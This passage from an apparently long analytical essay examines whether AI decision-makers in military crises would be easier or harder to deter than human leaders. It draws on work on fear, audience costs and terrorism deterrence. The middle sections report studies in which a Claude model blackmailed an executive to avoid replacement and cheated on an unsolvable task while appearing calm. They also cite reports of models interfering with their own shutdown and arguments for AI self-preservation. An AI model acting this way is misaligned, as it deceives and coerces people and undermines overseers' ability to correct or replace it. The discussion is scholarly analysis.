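Threats can also provoke defiance. Payne observes that wounded prestige can motivate people to fight and make them fight harder, and that an AI indifferent to prestige might not respond to a provocation the same way. If so, it could be safe to send an AI a public ultimatum that would enrage a president.

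A machine without fear would not exaggerate the chance of an enemy strike. But if the evidence supported a 40% chance, it would still attack first, because striking first would still be an advantage.

### Fatigue and the long crisis

Sieges, blockades and bombing campaigns are meant to wear people down over weeks or years, but they could also work on an AI that never tires, because much of their effect doesn't depend on fatigue. Losses mount, supplies run out, and each week of fighting is more evidence that the enemy intends to continue. An AI that counted losses and revised its estimates could concede for all of these reasons. The soldiers, factories and civilians it depended on would also still wear out.

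An AI would not give in out of dread of another night of bombing. Payne's point about changing goals also applies here. A population may decide in the sixth month of a war that a province is no longer worth fighting for. Unless someone updated its instructions, an AI would still be following those from the first month, and would hold out longer than the people it served. In that respect it would be harder to compel than a human leader.

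Exhaustion is an unreliable tool of coercion because tired people also make mistakes. In a study published in 2000, Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer found that people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours did as badly on some tests as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. Leaders and officers in a crisis can easily stay awake longer than that.

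A Soviet submarine captain may have come close to a disastrous mistake of this kind on 27 October 1962. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force his submarine, B-59, to surface, and their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had endured extreme heat and foul air and had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain thought war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. After talking to two other officers, the captain surfaced instead. Other Soviet veterans have disputed parts of this account. If Orlov was right, the American effort to force the submarine to surface nearly led its captain to fire the torpedo.

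An AI in the captain's place would not have suffered from the heat or lack of sleep, and Johnson lists fewer errors from fatigue among the possible benefits of military AI. But the AI would have been just as cut off from Moscow. Its decision whether to surface would have depended on how it interpreted explosions that the Americans meant as a signal.

### Do language models have anything like fear?

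The weightless argument assumes that AI decision-makers have no emotions. That assumption is safe for fixed rules and ordinary optimising software, but less safe for language models, because they learn from text by and about people who were afraid, angry or desperate.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the stated dose rose towards a lethal level, though nothing else in the message changed.

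The patterns also affect what the model chooses. Researchers can "steer" a model by strengthening or weakening a pattern while the model is running. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while Claude read about an activity made Claude more likely to pick that activity over others, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern made it less likely.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which Claude faced something like a threat. Claude played an email assistant and learned from the company's messages that another AI was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern or weakening the "nervous" one raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" one lowered it.

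Something like nervousness seems to have held the model back, while something like desperation drove it to act. The desperation resembles that of Lebow's cornered leaders, who took risks because they saw no way to back down. But the experiment did not test a deterrent threat, because the company had attached no condition to its plan and the model would have gained nothing by holding back. The released version also rarely resorts to blackmail.

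A model may have a rough counterpart to being worn down. When the researchers gave Claude a programming task that it could not complete honestly, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure and peaked as Claude considered cheating. Artificially strengthening the pattern made Claude cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed, so an observer could mistake it for calm.

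Critics dispute how much of this should be called emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that simple statistics about which words appear together could identify the emotion in similar stories, even without the emotion words, so finding such patterns is weak evidence of emotion on its own. That objection doesn't explain the steering results, where changing the pattern changed the behaviour.

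*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's patterns influence its output but do not reorganise its attention, motivation and speed of decision the way fear does in an animal. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the findings as evidence of emotion concepts, not complete emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state in its internal activity. The patterns mostly track whatever is relevant to the current passage. For deterrence, whether a model feels fear matters less than whether frightening or distressing messages change what it does.

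Frightening text can change what a language model writes about itself. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire for humans. Its average score rose from 30.8, which counts as little or no anxiety, to 67.8 after it read accounts of traumatic events. A military story produced the highest score, 77.2. The researchers use "anxiety" as a metaphor, and they did not test whether the model's decisions changed.

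Ho and colleagues did test decisions, by having each model imagine a scene designed to evoke an emotion before it played the card game. On average, this made no significant difference to the model's choices. But in some setups, anger made models less sensitive to penalties, so they would be harder to deter, much as angry people are.

Tak and colleagues found far larger effects when they told a model outright what to feel. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model that reasons before it answers, a choice between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. With no emotional prompt, it nearly always chose whichever was worth more on average. When told to be angry, it sometimes gambled even when the guaranteed sum was worth more. When told to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds.

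The model may only have been playing a role. In one example the researchers give of its reasoning, it concludes that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. When they induced fear by steering its internal activity, the effect was milder, and the model still took better odds into account. In a related experiment, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) found that emotional steering shifted the criterion a model used to judge hazards from images and text.

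Qwen3-4B is much smaller than the models a government would probably use, and these gambles offered only gains. Even so, the results do not fit the idea that deterrence depends on fear. The model responded most to changes in the odds and the sums on offer when it had no emotional prompt. When told to be afraid, it held back whatever the odds and sums, like the peaceful system described earlier.

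## What can be threatened when the decision-maker has no life or office to lose?

A head of government who loses a war can also lose their office, freedom or life, so even a leader who felt no fear would have personal reasons to take a threat seriously. Adversaries aim threats at all three. An AI decision-maker has no office, freedom or life to lose in the usual sense. Whether that makes it harder to deter depends on how much personal stakes contribute to deterring humans, and on what else an adversary could threaten.

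### What leaders stand to lose

What happens to leaders after they lose office depends largely on how they lose it. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that about 8% of leaders who left office by their country's normal procedures went on to suffer exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those whom rivals forced out, usually in a coup.

International conflict barely changed a leader's risk of losing office by normal procedures, but it significantly affected the risk of forcible removal. Voters can remove even a victorious leader, as they did Winston Churchill in 1945 and George H. W. Bush in 1992, but neither man faced exile, prison or death as a result.

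Fear of a coup can make leaders harder to deter, even though they have far more at stake. In 1978 Idi Amin, Uganda's military ruler, faced a revolt in his own army and sent troops into Tanzania after the rebels who had fled there. Goemans points out that a war lets such a leader send opponents to the front. He argues that the old idea that leaders start wars to stay in power holds only for those who fear being removed by force.

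The same fear can prolong a war. Goemans found that the fates leaders expected after losing office explained why the German and Russian governments kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. Suppose a leader expects an 80% chance of exile, prison or death after any defeat, large or small, and an 8% chance after a victory. Fighting on with only a 10% chance of winning lowers that personal risk to about 73%, however many soldiers die. In later work with Alexandre Debs, Goemans argued that leaders make concessions more readily when losing office is less dangerous for them. An AI with no life or office to lose would not have this reason to keep fighting.

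### Threats aimed at the leader

Adversaries often try to exploit these stakes. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a directive that put more emphasis on Soviet leaders and their command posts in American nuclear targeting, on the theory that the leaders valued their own survival and rule above almost anything else. In March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq or face an invasion, but Saddam stayed. The United States and the European Union froze Vladimir Putin's personal assets in February 2022, and the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest the following year, but Russia kept fighting in Ukraine.

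We can't tell from a few famous failures how often such threats work, but they do point to one reason the threats can fail. Leaders will give in to save themselves only if they believe they would then be safe. Amin fled in 1979, when the war turned against him, and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death. In 2011 the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi turned down several offers of sanctuary and fought until rebels killed him. Some commentators blamed his refusal on the International Criminal Court's warrant for his arrest, arguing that it made any promise of safe exile hard to believe.

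### What an attacker could do to software

An AI model consists of files of numbers produced by training, and it needs suitable computers to run on. Destroying one data centre does not destroy the model if engineers can load the files somewhere else. Suppose an attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each copy. It would destroy every copy about 73% of the time if there were three, but only about 35% of the time if there were ten. A restored copy might lack whatever the lost one had learned since the last backup, but that is more like memory loss than death.

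Prison and exile have no obvious equivalent for software, and an AI has no bank account to freeze. It can lose something like office, because its operators can replace it with a different model or retrain it to pursue different goals. That power belongs mainly to its own government, but an adversary could demand the replacement as part of a settlement, or try to corrupt the model's files in a cyberattack. Neither threat would influence the AI's decisions unless the AI cared whether it, or its goals, lasted.

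### Why an AI might protect itself anyway

An AI could easily have a reason to avoid being turned off, even if it doesn't enjoy existing. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess once someone has turned it off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader version of the argument, which he calls instrumental convergence. Most goals about the future are easier to achieve if the agent still exists to pursue them, so agents with very different goals should tend to protect themselves. They should also resist changes to their goals, because an agent is unlikely to achieve something it no longer wants. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving goals may matter more than survival. An AI that exists in many copies has little reason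 to protect any particular one, as long as some system keeps pursuing the same goal.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine the idea for agents whose basic desires are random. He found that rationality alone would bias them towards preserving their desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and towards choices that leave less to chance. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with their own shutdown or replacement, although how often they did so varied greatly with the model and its instructions.

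An AI can therefore have something to lose, but its self-preservation is weaker than most people's because survival matters to it only as far as it serves the goal. Suppose an AI has orders to keep control of a port and expects a 70% chance of success if it holds its fire. Sinking the approaching fleet would raise that to 85%, but the enemy would then certainly destroy the AI. If a backup or a human staff could take over, and the loss of the AI lowered the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, attacking would still leave a 75% chance, so the threat would not deter the AI. If nobody could take over and the chance fell to 30%, the threat would deter it. In the simple model, a good backup makes C small.

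An AI that needs to survive only to complete its goal has no reason to survive afterwards. If its only order is to destroy a bridge, a threat to destroy the AI after the bridge has fallen should not deter it.

### Reaching what the AI values

Even an AI that wanted to survive could be hard to threaten, because an adversary would have to know what to target and be able to hit it. A president almost certainly wants to stay alive, but training might leave an AI attached to one particular set of files, to any system that shares its goals, or to neither, and its developers may not be sure which. The adversary would also have to find the copies, some of them perhaps in commercial data centres deep inside the other state's territory. Striking those would be a major attack on that state, so the AI might reasonably doubt that the adversary would carry it out.

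Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, discuss a similar difficulty, the "return address problem": terrorists are hard to threaten with retaliation because they are hard to find. They reply that a state can hurt a group's prospects without finding its members, by arming the government the group is fighting, supporting the group's rivals or restricting its fund-raising. Similarly, an adversary that couldn't locate a single copy of an AI could still reinforce the territory the AI had orders to take.

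Assurance may be an even bigger obstacle. An adversary that saw an AI commander as a danger in itself might want to destroy it however it behaved, and the AI would then gain no safety by holding back. Critics have raised the same objection to deterring terrorists, since a state that is trying to destroy a group has little to offer it in return for restraint. The political scientist Alex Wilner answers in *Fencing in Warfare* that a state can still deter particular acts during a war. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, gives the example of a state that fights a group while deterring it from acquiring nuclear or chemical weapons. This works only if the state can still make things worse for the group, and the same would be true of an AI already under attack.

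### Lessons from people who accept death

People who accept death are probably the closest human comparison to an AI with a good backup. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many officials and scholars concluded that deterrence would not work on terrorists, partly because punishment does not frighten someone who is willing to die. Wilner argues in *Global Counterterrorism* that this conclusion rests on the mistaken belief that terrorist groups are irrational and suicidal and have no hierarchy or territory.

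Trager and Zagorcheva accept that some terrorists value their political aims far above their lives. But they argue that this makes the aims themselves a good thing to threaten, because people who care intensely about a cause are reluctant to run even small risks with it. Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political goals, then made that policy conditional on the group not cooperating with al-Qaida. Members who were ready to die could still want to keep those gains.

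Another of their cases is less encouraging. In 1996 Israel tried to break the Lebanese movement Hezbollah with air strikes and artillery. About 400,000 people fled north, but rockets kept landing in northern Israel. The fighting ended when Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that this agreement had generally limited the conflict. A few months after their article came out, Hezbollah raided across the border and a full war followed.

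Threats to a cause also need some overlap between what the two sides want. If their preferences are exactly opposed, no outcome is better for both than fighting, so a threat has no bargain to enforce. Trager and Zagorcheva think that only parts of al-Qaida are this opposed to the United States. An AI could be this opposed to an adversary if its only instruction were to take the whole of a province the adversary would never give up. If it were also instructed to protect its own state's trade and territory, the adversary would have much more to bargain with.

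Denial works on people who accept death, because someone willing to die for a successful attack may be unwilling to die for a failed one. For this reason, Trager and Zagorcheva recommend acting against the early stages of a plot. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with an 80% chance of success. At the outset, the plan has a 33% chance of working, so a person who is willing to die only if the chance of success is at least 50% will not begin. After three stages have succeeded, the chance is 64%, and the same person will continue. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI planning a long campaign.

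Denial can also divert an attack without preventing it. Analysts think al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because American facilities in the Middle East were better protected. Trager and Zagorcheva count this as a partial success for denial, since the attackers had to choose less valuable targets. An AI blocked on one route would presumably look for a less protected one too.

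Some of the methods in this literature would work on an AI only indirectly. Wilner proposes undermining a group's legitimacy among the people whose support it needs, but an AI has no recruits to lose. Sin describes pressure through a third party, as when the United States warns that it will hold Iran responsible for an attack by Hezbollah. For an AI, the obvious third party is the government that operates it, whose officials have lives and offices to lose. They can change the AI's orders or turn it off, if they still have the authority and enough time to use it.

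Threats to a cause may be less effective than the evidence from terrorism suggests. The people who order suicide attacks rarely carry them out, and most of the research concerns organisations whose leaders want to live. Some of the restraint that looks like concern for the cause may come from threats against the leaders themselves.

### Which threats lose their force

An AI has nothing that prosecution or personal sanctions could take away, and a threat to destroy it can deter it only if it must survive to reach its goal and nothing could replace it. A coercer may lose less leverage than this suggests, because threats against human leaders often lack a believable promise of safety if they comply, and a leader who expects ruin either way may prefer to fight on.

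Threats against a country's cities, army or economy do not depend on the decision-maker's own survival, so they can still deter an AI if its goals give weight to those losses. Denial and threats to the cause are the most robust, because an AI that did not care whether its mission succeeded would have little reason to attack. A missile aimed at a data centre might also influence the AI mainly as a threat of denial, because losing its computers halfway through a campaign could make the campaign fail even if engineers restored the AI the following week.

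The officials who put an AI in charge can still die or go to prison. Threats against them can influence whether they hand over authority and whether they take it back, but not the choices the AI makes while it holds that authority.

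## Is it easier to back down without a domestic audience?

Elected leaders rarely risk prison or death when they lose office, but they still work hard to keep it. They can lose votes by fighting a war that goes badly, which gives them a reason to yield to a foreign threat. They can also lose votes by threatening a war and then backing down, which gives them a reason to resist. An AI decision-maker doesn't stand for election, so it might have neither reason.

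### How audience costs work

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat or commitment and then backing down. The best-known theory of them is in Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model of a crisis, two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Audience costs grow as the public confrontation continues, so retreating on the first day harms a leader less than retreating after a month of speeches and troop movements.

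*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011), which goes on to criticise the theory, describes two ways these costs can affect a crisis. A public threat signals resolve, because a bluffing leader would be reluctant to risk humiliation. It can also lock the leader in, because someone who did not originally think the dispute was worth a war may come to prefer fighting to a humiliating retreat. An adversary who sees this in time should give way. If both leaders lock themselves in before either realises it, they may fight a war that neither wanted at the start.

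Fearon concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Visible differences in military strength, or in how much each side wants what is in dispute, have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both governments considered them before entering it. Democracies should therefore do well in crises, since voters can easily punish a leader who retreats.

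Voters' anger at leaders who back down can make a threat either more or less effective. Suppose a president publicly threatens to bomb a neighbouring country if it invades a disputed province. If the president's voters punish bluffing, the neighbour's prime minister has more reason to believe the threat. But if the prime minister has promised voters at home to take the province, their anger at a retreat makes it harder to call off the invasion.

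### The cost of backing down in the simple model

The president's audience costs raise p, the prime minister's estimate of the probability of punishment. The prime minister's own audience costs raise p*, the threshold that this estimate has to exceed. Let A be what the prime minister would lose by backing down. Holding back is now worth −A, not zero, so it is the better choice when

(1 − p) × B − p × C < −A

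which gives a threshold of

p* = (B + A) / (B + C)

With B = 10, C = 90 and A = 5, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. A threat that the prime minister considers 12% likely to be genuine would have worked before the promise to voters but fails after it. If A grows to 20 as the crisis continues, the threshold reaches 30%. Once A is as large as C, the threshold reaches 100% and the prime minister is locked in.

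A foreign threat can itself increase A. *A Preference for War*, a study of political incentives in crises co-written by the political scientist Robert Trager, found that leaders are sometimes most popular when they split a disputed good equally with the other side. But belligerent language from a foreign leader makes a compromise look imposed and gives the leader more incentive to go to war. In the example, a private warning that raised p from 5% to 12% would stop the invasion, but a public ultimatum that also raised A from 0 to 5 would not.

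Promises can also encourage restraint. Levy and colleagues argue in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* that if voters dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. In their survey experiment, presidents lost support for breaking either kind of promise, though they lost more for backing down from a threat. If the prime minister had promised peace and would lose 3 by breaking that promise, the threshold would fall from 10% to 7%.

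A leader may also accept a large audience cost if backing down seems likely to bring lasting peace. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) makes this point with a model of repeated disputes. A prime minister who expected another ultimatum next year would have much less reason to accept humiliation now, so the problem of assurance arises here too.

### How voters restrain leaders

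Voters also punish leaders for wars that are costly or end in defeat, whether or not anyone made a threat beforehand. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who would have to fight a war and pay for it would hesitate to start one. In March 1952, with the Korean War deadlocked, President Harry Truman announced that he would not seek another term. President Lyndon Johnson did the same in March 1968, during the Vietnam War.

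This restraint adds to the cost of punishment. Let W be the leader's political loss if the other side carries out its threat and the war goes badly. The threshold becomes

p* = (B + A) / (B + C + W)

If the prime minister has made no commitment and W is 50, the threshold is 10 / 150, or about 7%. Fear of voters therefore makes the prime minister easier to deter.

Some publics want a war, however, and a leader who refuses to fight may then lose support without having made a threat. This loss also raises the threshold. It isn't an audience cost in Fearon's sense, because the voters object to the policy rather than to a broken commitment. Much of the argument over the evidence is about how to tell these two reactions apart.

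### Do publics really punish retreat?

The first direct evidence came from survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007). Tomz asked Americans to imagine that one country had invaded another. In one version, the president stayed out, and in another, he threatened to use force against the invader but did nothing when the invasion continued. The outcome was the same, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. This gap grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active people. Tomz also found preliminary evidence that people objected because they cared about the country's or leader's reputation abroad.

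Later experiments found similar reactions after the country had become more divided. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for making threats and then backing down. But Tomz did not test whether leaders lose more approval by backing down or by going to war, which is the comparison a locked-in leader has to make. Trager and Lynn Vavreck did so in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, measuring presidential approval after every possible outcome, including war.

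For an audience cost to make a threat credible, the other side also has to know about it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this with 1,404 Americans. Participants read about a country that objected to a US military base in a neighbouring state. Some read that its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and others read that the leader made no threat. Participants expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after no threat. The expected drop was similar whether the country was a democracy (27.1 points) or a dictatorship (30.0 points).

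Historians and political scientists who have looked for audience costs in real crises have found much less evidence of them. Snyder and Borghard reviewed crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. Leaders usually avoid committing themselves to a specific response. They warn of "grave consequences", or promise to respond at a time and place of their choosing. If they back down, they can claim that the adversary's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that some milder step had fulfilled the threat. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending it fighter aircraft.

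Snyder and Borghard also found that voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it matched the leader's earlier words. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, audience costs added little to the pressure on the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury. He published uncompromising diplomatic letters, which seemed to make it harder for him to back down against France, but the British public and much of his cabinet were already demanding that he stand firm.

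The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after examining about a dozen great-power crises. The Cuban Missile Crisis is a particularly difficult case for the theory. Fearon used President Kennedy's televised speech as an example of a leader putting his reputation at stake, but Takei and colleagues cite Trachtenberg's evidence that Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics.

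Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so the largest audience costs rarely appear in the historical record. This is a fair point, similar to Fearon's argument about why credible threats can look ineffective. But leaders do sometimes back down, and Snyder and Borghard found that the British public did not punish the government for its retreat in the Suez crisis of 1956.

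Surveys show that many people dislike empty threats when a researcher describes one to them. Historical cases suggest that leaders can usually avoid or soften that reaction. The domestic penalty for backing down is probably above zero for most leaders, but often much smaller than the theory requires.

Autocrats also have domestic audiences. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that generals, party officials and other powerful insiders can punish an autocrat for backing down if they have the means and the motive to act together. Foreign governments must also be able to see this danger for it to make the autocrat's threats more credible. In her analysis of military disputes, democracies were no better than most autocracies at generating audience costs. An autocrat's audience may be small, but coups show that it can impose far worse punishments than losing an election. Comparing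 an AI only with elected presidents would therefore leave out many of the leaders for whom backing down is dangerous.

### What changes when an AI decides

If an AI calls off an invasion, it loses no votes, but the government that deployed it might. That government could instruct the AI to protect the government's standing at home, or never to retreat from a position it has announced. The cost of backing down would then be part of the AI's goals, and might be harder to escape than a human leader's audience costs. A prime minister can back down by deciding that a threat didn't quite cover what the other side did, but an AI that followed its instructions literally might not.

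Part of A would matter even to an AI that cared nothing for elections. If a state backs down, other governments may take its next threat less seriously, which harms its interests whatever its voters think. An AI instructed to protect those interests would have good reason to count that harm, but it could ignore the additional loss to one politician's career.

An AI might also weigh public opinion because it learned to do so from human writing. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that it was the leader of a nuclear-armed power and asked whether it would order an invasion. The model answered on a scale from 0 to 100. Chupilkin used five scenarios and varied seven facts in each, such as the likely number of deaths and the chance of a quick victory. He ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 64,000 answers.

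Raising domestic support for the war from 25% to 65% increased the model's score by 23 to 30 points, depending on the scenario. This was slightly more than the effect of raising the chance of victory from 30% or less to 70% or more. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered the score by roughly 5 to 10 points. Although the model faced no voters, domestic support affected its score more than any of these costs did. Chupilkin found broadly similar results with four other models available at the time, although one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, oddly became less willing to invade when victory was more likely.

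The expected costs affected GPT-4o mini's choice mainly when public support and the chance of victory were both high. This could mean costs restrain a model most when it is otherwise inclined to attack, which would be useful for deterrence. It may also be an effect of the scale, because a score already close to zero has little room to fall.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Chupilkin asked them to play a national leader. A newer model told that it was a military planning system might give public opinion less weight. His experiment also varied support for a war rather than anger at a broken threat, so it is better evidence that models imitate political restraint than that they fear backing down. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that his models never chose a concession, and he suggests this was because they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

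### Who gets the blame for a machine's decision

The government's political costs depend on whether voters hold it responsible for what the AI does. The cost of backing down (A) falls if voters blame the AI for a retreat, and the cost of war (W) falls if they blame it for a disastrous war. Researchers have studied how people divide blame between humans and machines, but mostly in situations quite unlike an international crisis.

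*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, which varied how much of a drone's operation was automated and asked whom people blamed when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the human operator less when the drone had more autonomy.

Two studies of shared responsibility help explain this. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blaming one party more led people to blame the other less, whether the party was human or machine. People generally blamed whichever had broken a norm, but the human may be blamed more when both are at fault. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested cars with a human and an automated driver, and found that people blamed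 the machine less when both drivers had made an error. By analogy, a president who approved an AI's bad plan might receive most of the blame for it.

Other evidence suggests that people don't always let an official share the blame with an algorithm. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this for judges advised by a computer program and found no support for the expected shifts in blame, whether the judge followed the advice or rejected it.

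A head of government differs from all of these people because voters could blame them for putting the AI in charge. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. In every country, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI. The survey measured support for the technology, not willingness to punish a leader, but if an AI started a disastrous war, voters might punish the government for using AI as well as for the war.

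None of these experiments involved an AI that threatened war and then backed down. Researchers could test this directly by repeating Tomz's survey, telling some participants that an AI had issued the threat and others that an AI had decided not to carry it out. The penalty for backing down might be smaller in these cases. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that audience costs shrink considerably when a president can point to new information that made retreat sensible, and a president could easily cite an AI's revised assessment as such information.

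Such an excuse would also weaken the government's own threats. If its adversary knew the president could blame a retreat on the AI, a public threat would no longer put much of the president's reputation at risk. Automation can also have the opposite effect. Schwartz and Horowitz describe giving a machine control over a nuclear launch as another way to tie a leader's hands.

### Before and after a commitment

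Suppose a human leader and an AI both value success at 10 and put the harm to their country from punishment at 90. The leader would lose another 50 politically if punishment followed, and would also face an audience cost for abandoning a public commitment. The AI gives domestic politics no weight.

| Situation | Leader's threshold | AI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No public commitment | 7% | 10% |
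| Commitment with a small audience cost (A = 5) | 10% | 10% |
| Commitment with a large audience cost (A = 20) | 20% | 10% |

Before either makes a commitment, the AI is harder to deter than the leader. A threat with an 8% chance of being carried out would stop the leader but not the AI, because the leader fears a war with heavy losses. This difference would shrink or reverse if the leader's public wanted a war from the start. It would also shrink if the AI had learned to weigh public support as heavily as GPT-4o mini did.

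After a commitment, the AI can be easier to push back than a human leader, both when it is about to attack and when it has to withdraw forces it has already sent. In this example, that is true whenever the audience cost (A) is more than a tenth of what the leader would lose in a failed war (W). A can outweigh a much larger W because a leader who retreats is certain to incur A, while one who doesn't retreat loses W only if the other side carries out its threat.

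If Snyder and Borghard are right, few leaders reach the last row of the table, because they keep their threats vague and find excuses. An AI without an audience would then find it only slightly easier to back down than they do, and would still lack the restraint that voters impose before a crisis becomes public.

The AI's advantage in retreating also depends on the government accepting its decision. Suppose the leader in the last row has put the AI in charge, and both think there is a 15% chance of punishment. The AI would order a retreat, but the leader would lose 20 by accepting it and would do better to overrule the AI and attack.

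## Would calm calculation make an AI easier to deter?

In the last example, the leader and the AI agreed that punishment was 15% likely. Real leaders often misjudge this chance badly, as Argentina's did in 1982. An angry leader may dismiss a threat, and one who badly needs a success may explain it away. The best argument that an AI would be easier to deter is that it would estimate the chance of punishment accurately. If it then compared that estimate with the threshold, it would hold back whenever that was the better choice.

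### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone argues directly that calm calculation would make an AI easier to deter. The closest are the minority of writers who think AI could make nuclear war less likely. Herbert Lin reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that recent writing about AI in nuclear weapons systems is predominantly negative, though he based this on a single chatbot search.

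Jessica Cox and Heather Williams made an early optimistic case in *The Unavoidable Technology: How Artificial Intelligence Can Strengthen Nuclear Deterrence* (2021). Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient if armed forces implement it properly. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Messmer also sees a benefit for early warning, provided governments understand the risks better. Peters, in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how crises escalate, but thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

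Much of this concerns the state making the threat. Resilient forces make its retaliation more likely, which should raise p for any target, human or machine. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says more about the target's judgement. He points out that tired, angry and poorly trained people make deadly mistakes in war, and that algorithms might do some of their tasks better. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner would also give leaders more time to think, so a false alarm would put less pressure on them to strike first.

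Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear war less likely, and he worries most about the period when people trust a new system more than it deserves. Lonergan argues that deterrence tends to fail when states misperceive each other, so she expects AI that draws better inferences about an adversary's intentions to help, as long as the algorithms are reliable.

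### A noisy leader and an exact calculator

Suppose the deterrence threshold is 10%, as before, and the true chance of punishment is 15%. A human leader estimates that chance with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About two-thirds of the leader's estimates fall between 10% and 20%. About 16% fall below 10%, and in those cases the leader wrongly attacks. A decision-maker that calculates the chance exactly always estimates 15% and never attacks.

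If the true chance is 8%, the exact calculator always attacks, but the leader holds back whenever the error pushes the estimate above 10%, which happens about 34% of the time.

| True chance of punishment | Leader holds back | Exact calculator holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 0% |
| 8% | 34% | 0% |
| 12% | 66% | 100% |
| 15% | 84% | 100% |
| 20% | 98% | 100% |

Whether the leader or the calculator is easier to deter therefore depends on the threats they face. If half the threats carry a 15% chance of punishment and half carry an 8% chance, the leader holds back 59% of the time and the calculator 50%. The calculator holds back more often than the leader only if more than about 68% of the threats carry the 15% chance.

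Human errors are partly systematic. If the wishful thinking that Lebow described lowers every estimate of risk by 5 percentage points, a leader facing a 15% risk holds back only half the time. If fear raises every estimate by 5 points, a leader facing an 8% risk holds back 73% of the time. Replacing the leader with an exact calculator would therefore help deterrence most when the leader badly wants to attack and harm it most when the leader is already frightened.

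A real AI would make errors too. If its errors had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it would attack despite a 15% risk less than 1% of the time, and an 8% risk would still deter it 16% of the time. But if it also underestimated a certain kind of threat by an average of 6 points, it would estimate a 15% risk from that kind of threat at 9% on average and attack about 69% of the time, however calm it was.

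### Why better intelligence can weaken a threat

A government that is bluffing has already decided not to carry out its threat. Outsiders who can't see that decision can only estimate how often similar threats are real. The example instead assumes that a decision-maker who calculates well enough could find out the true chance of punishment.

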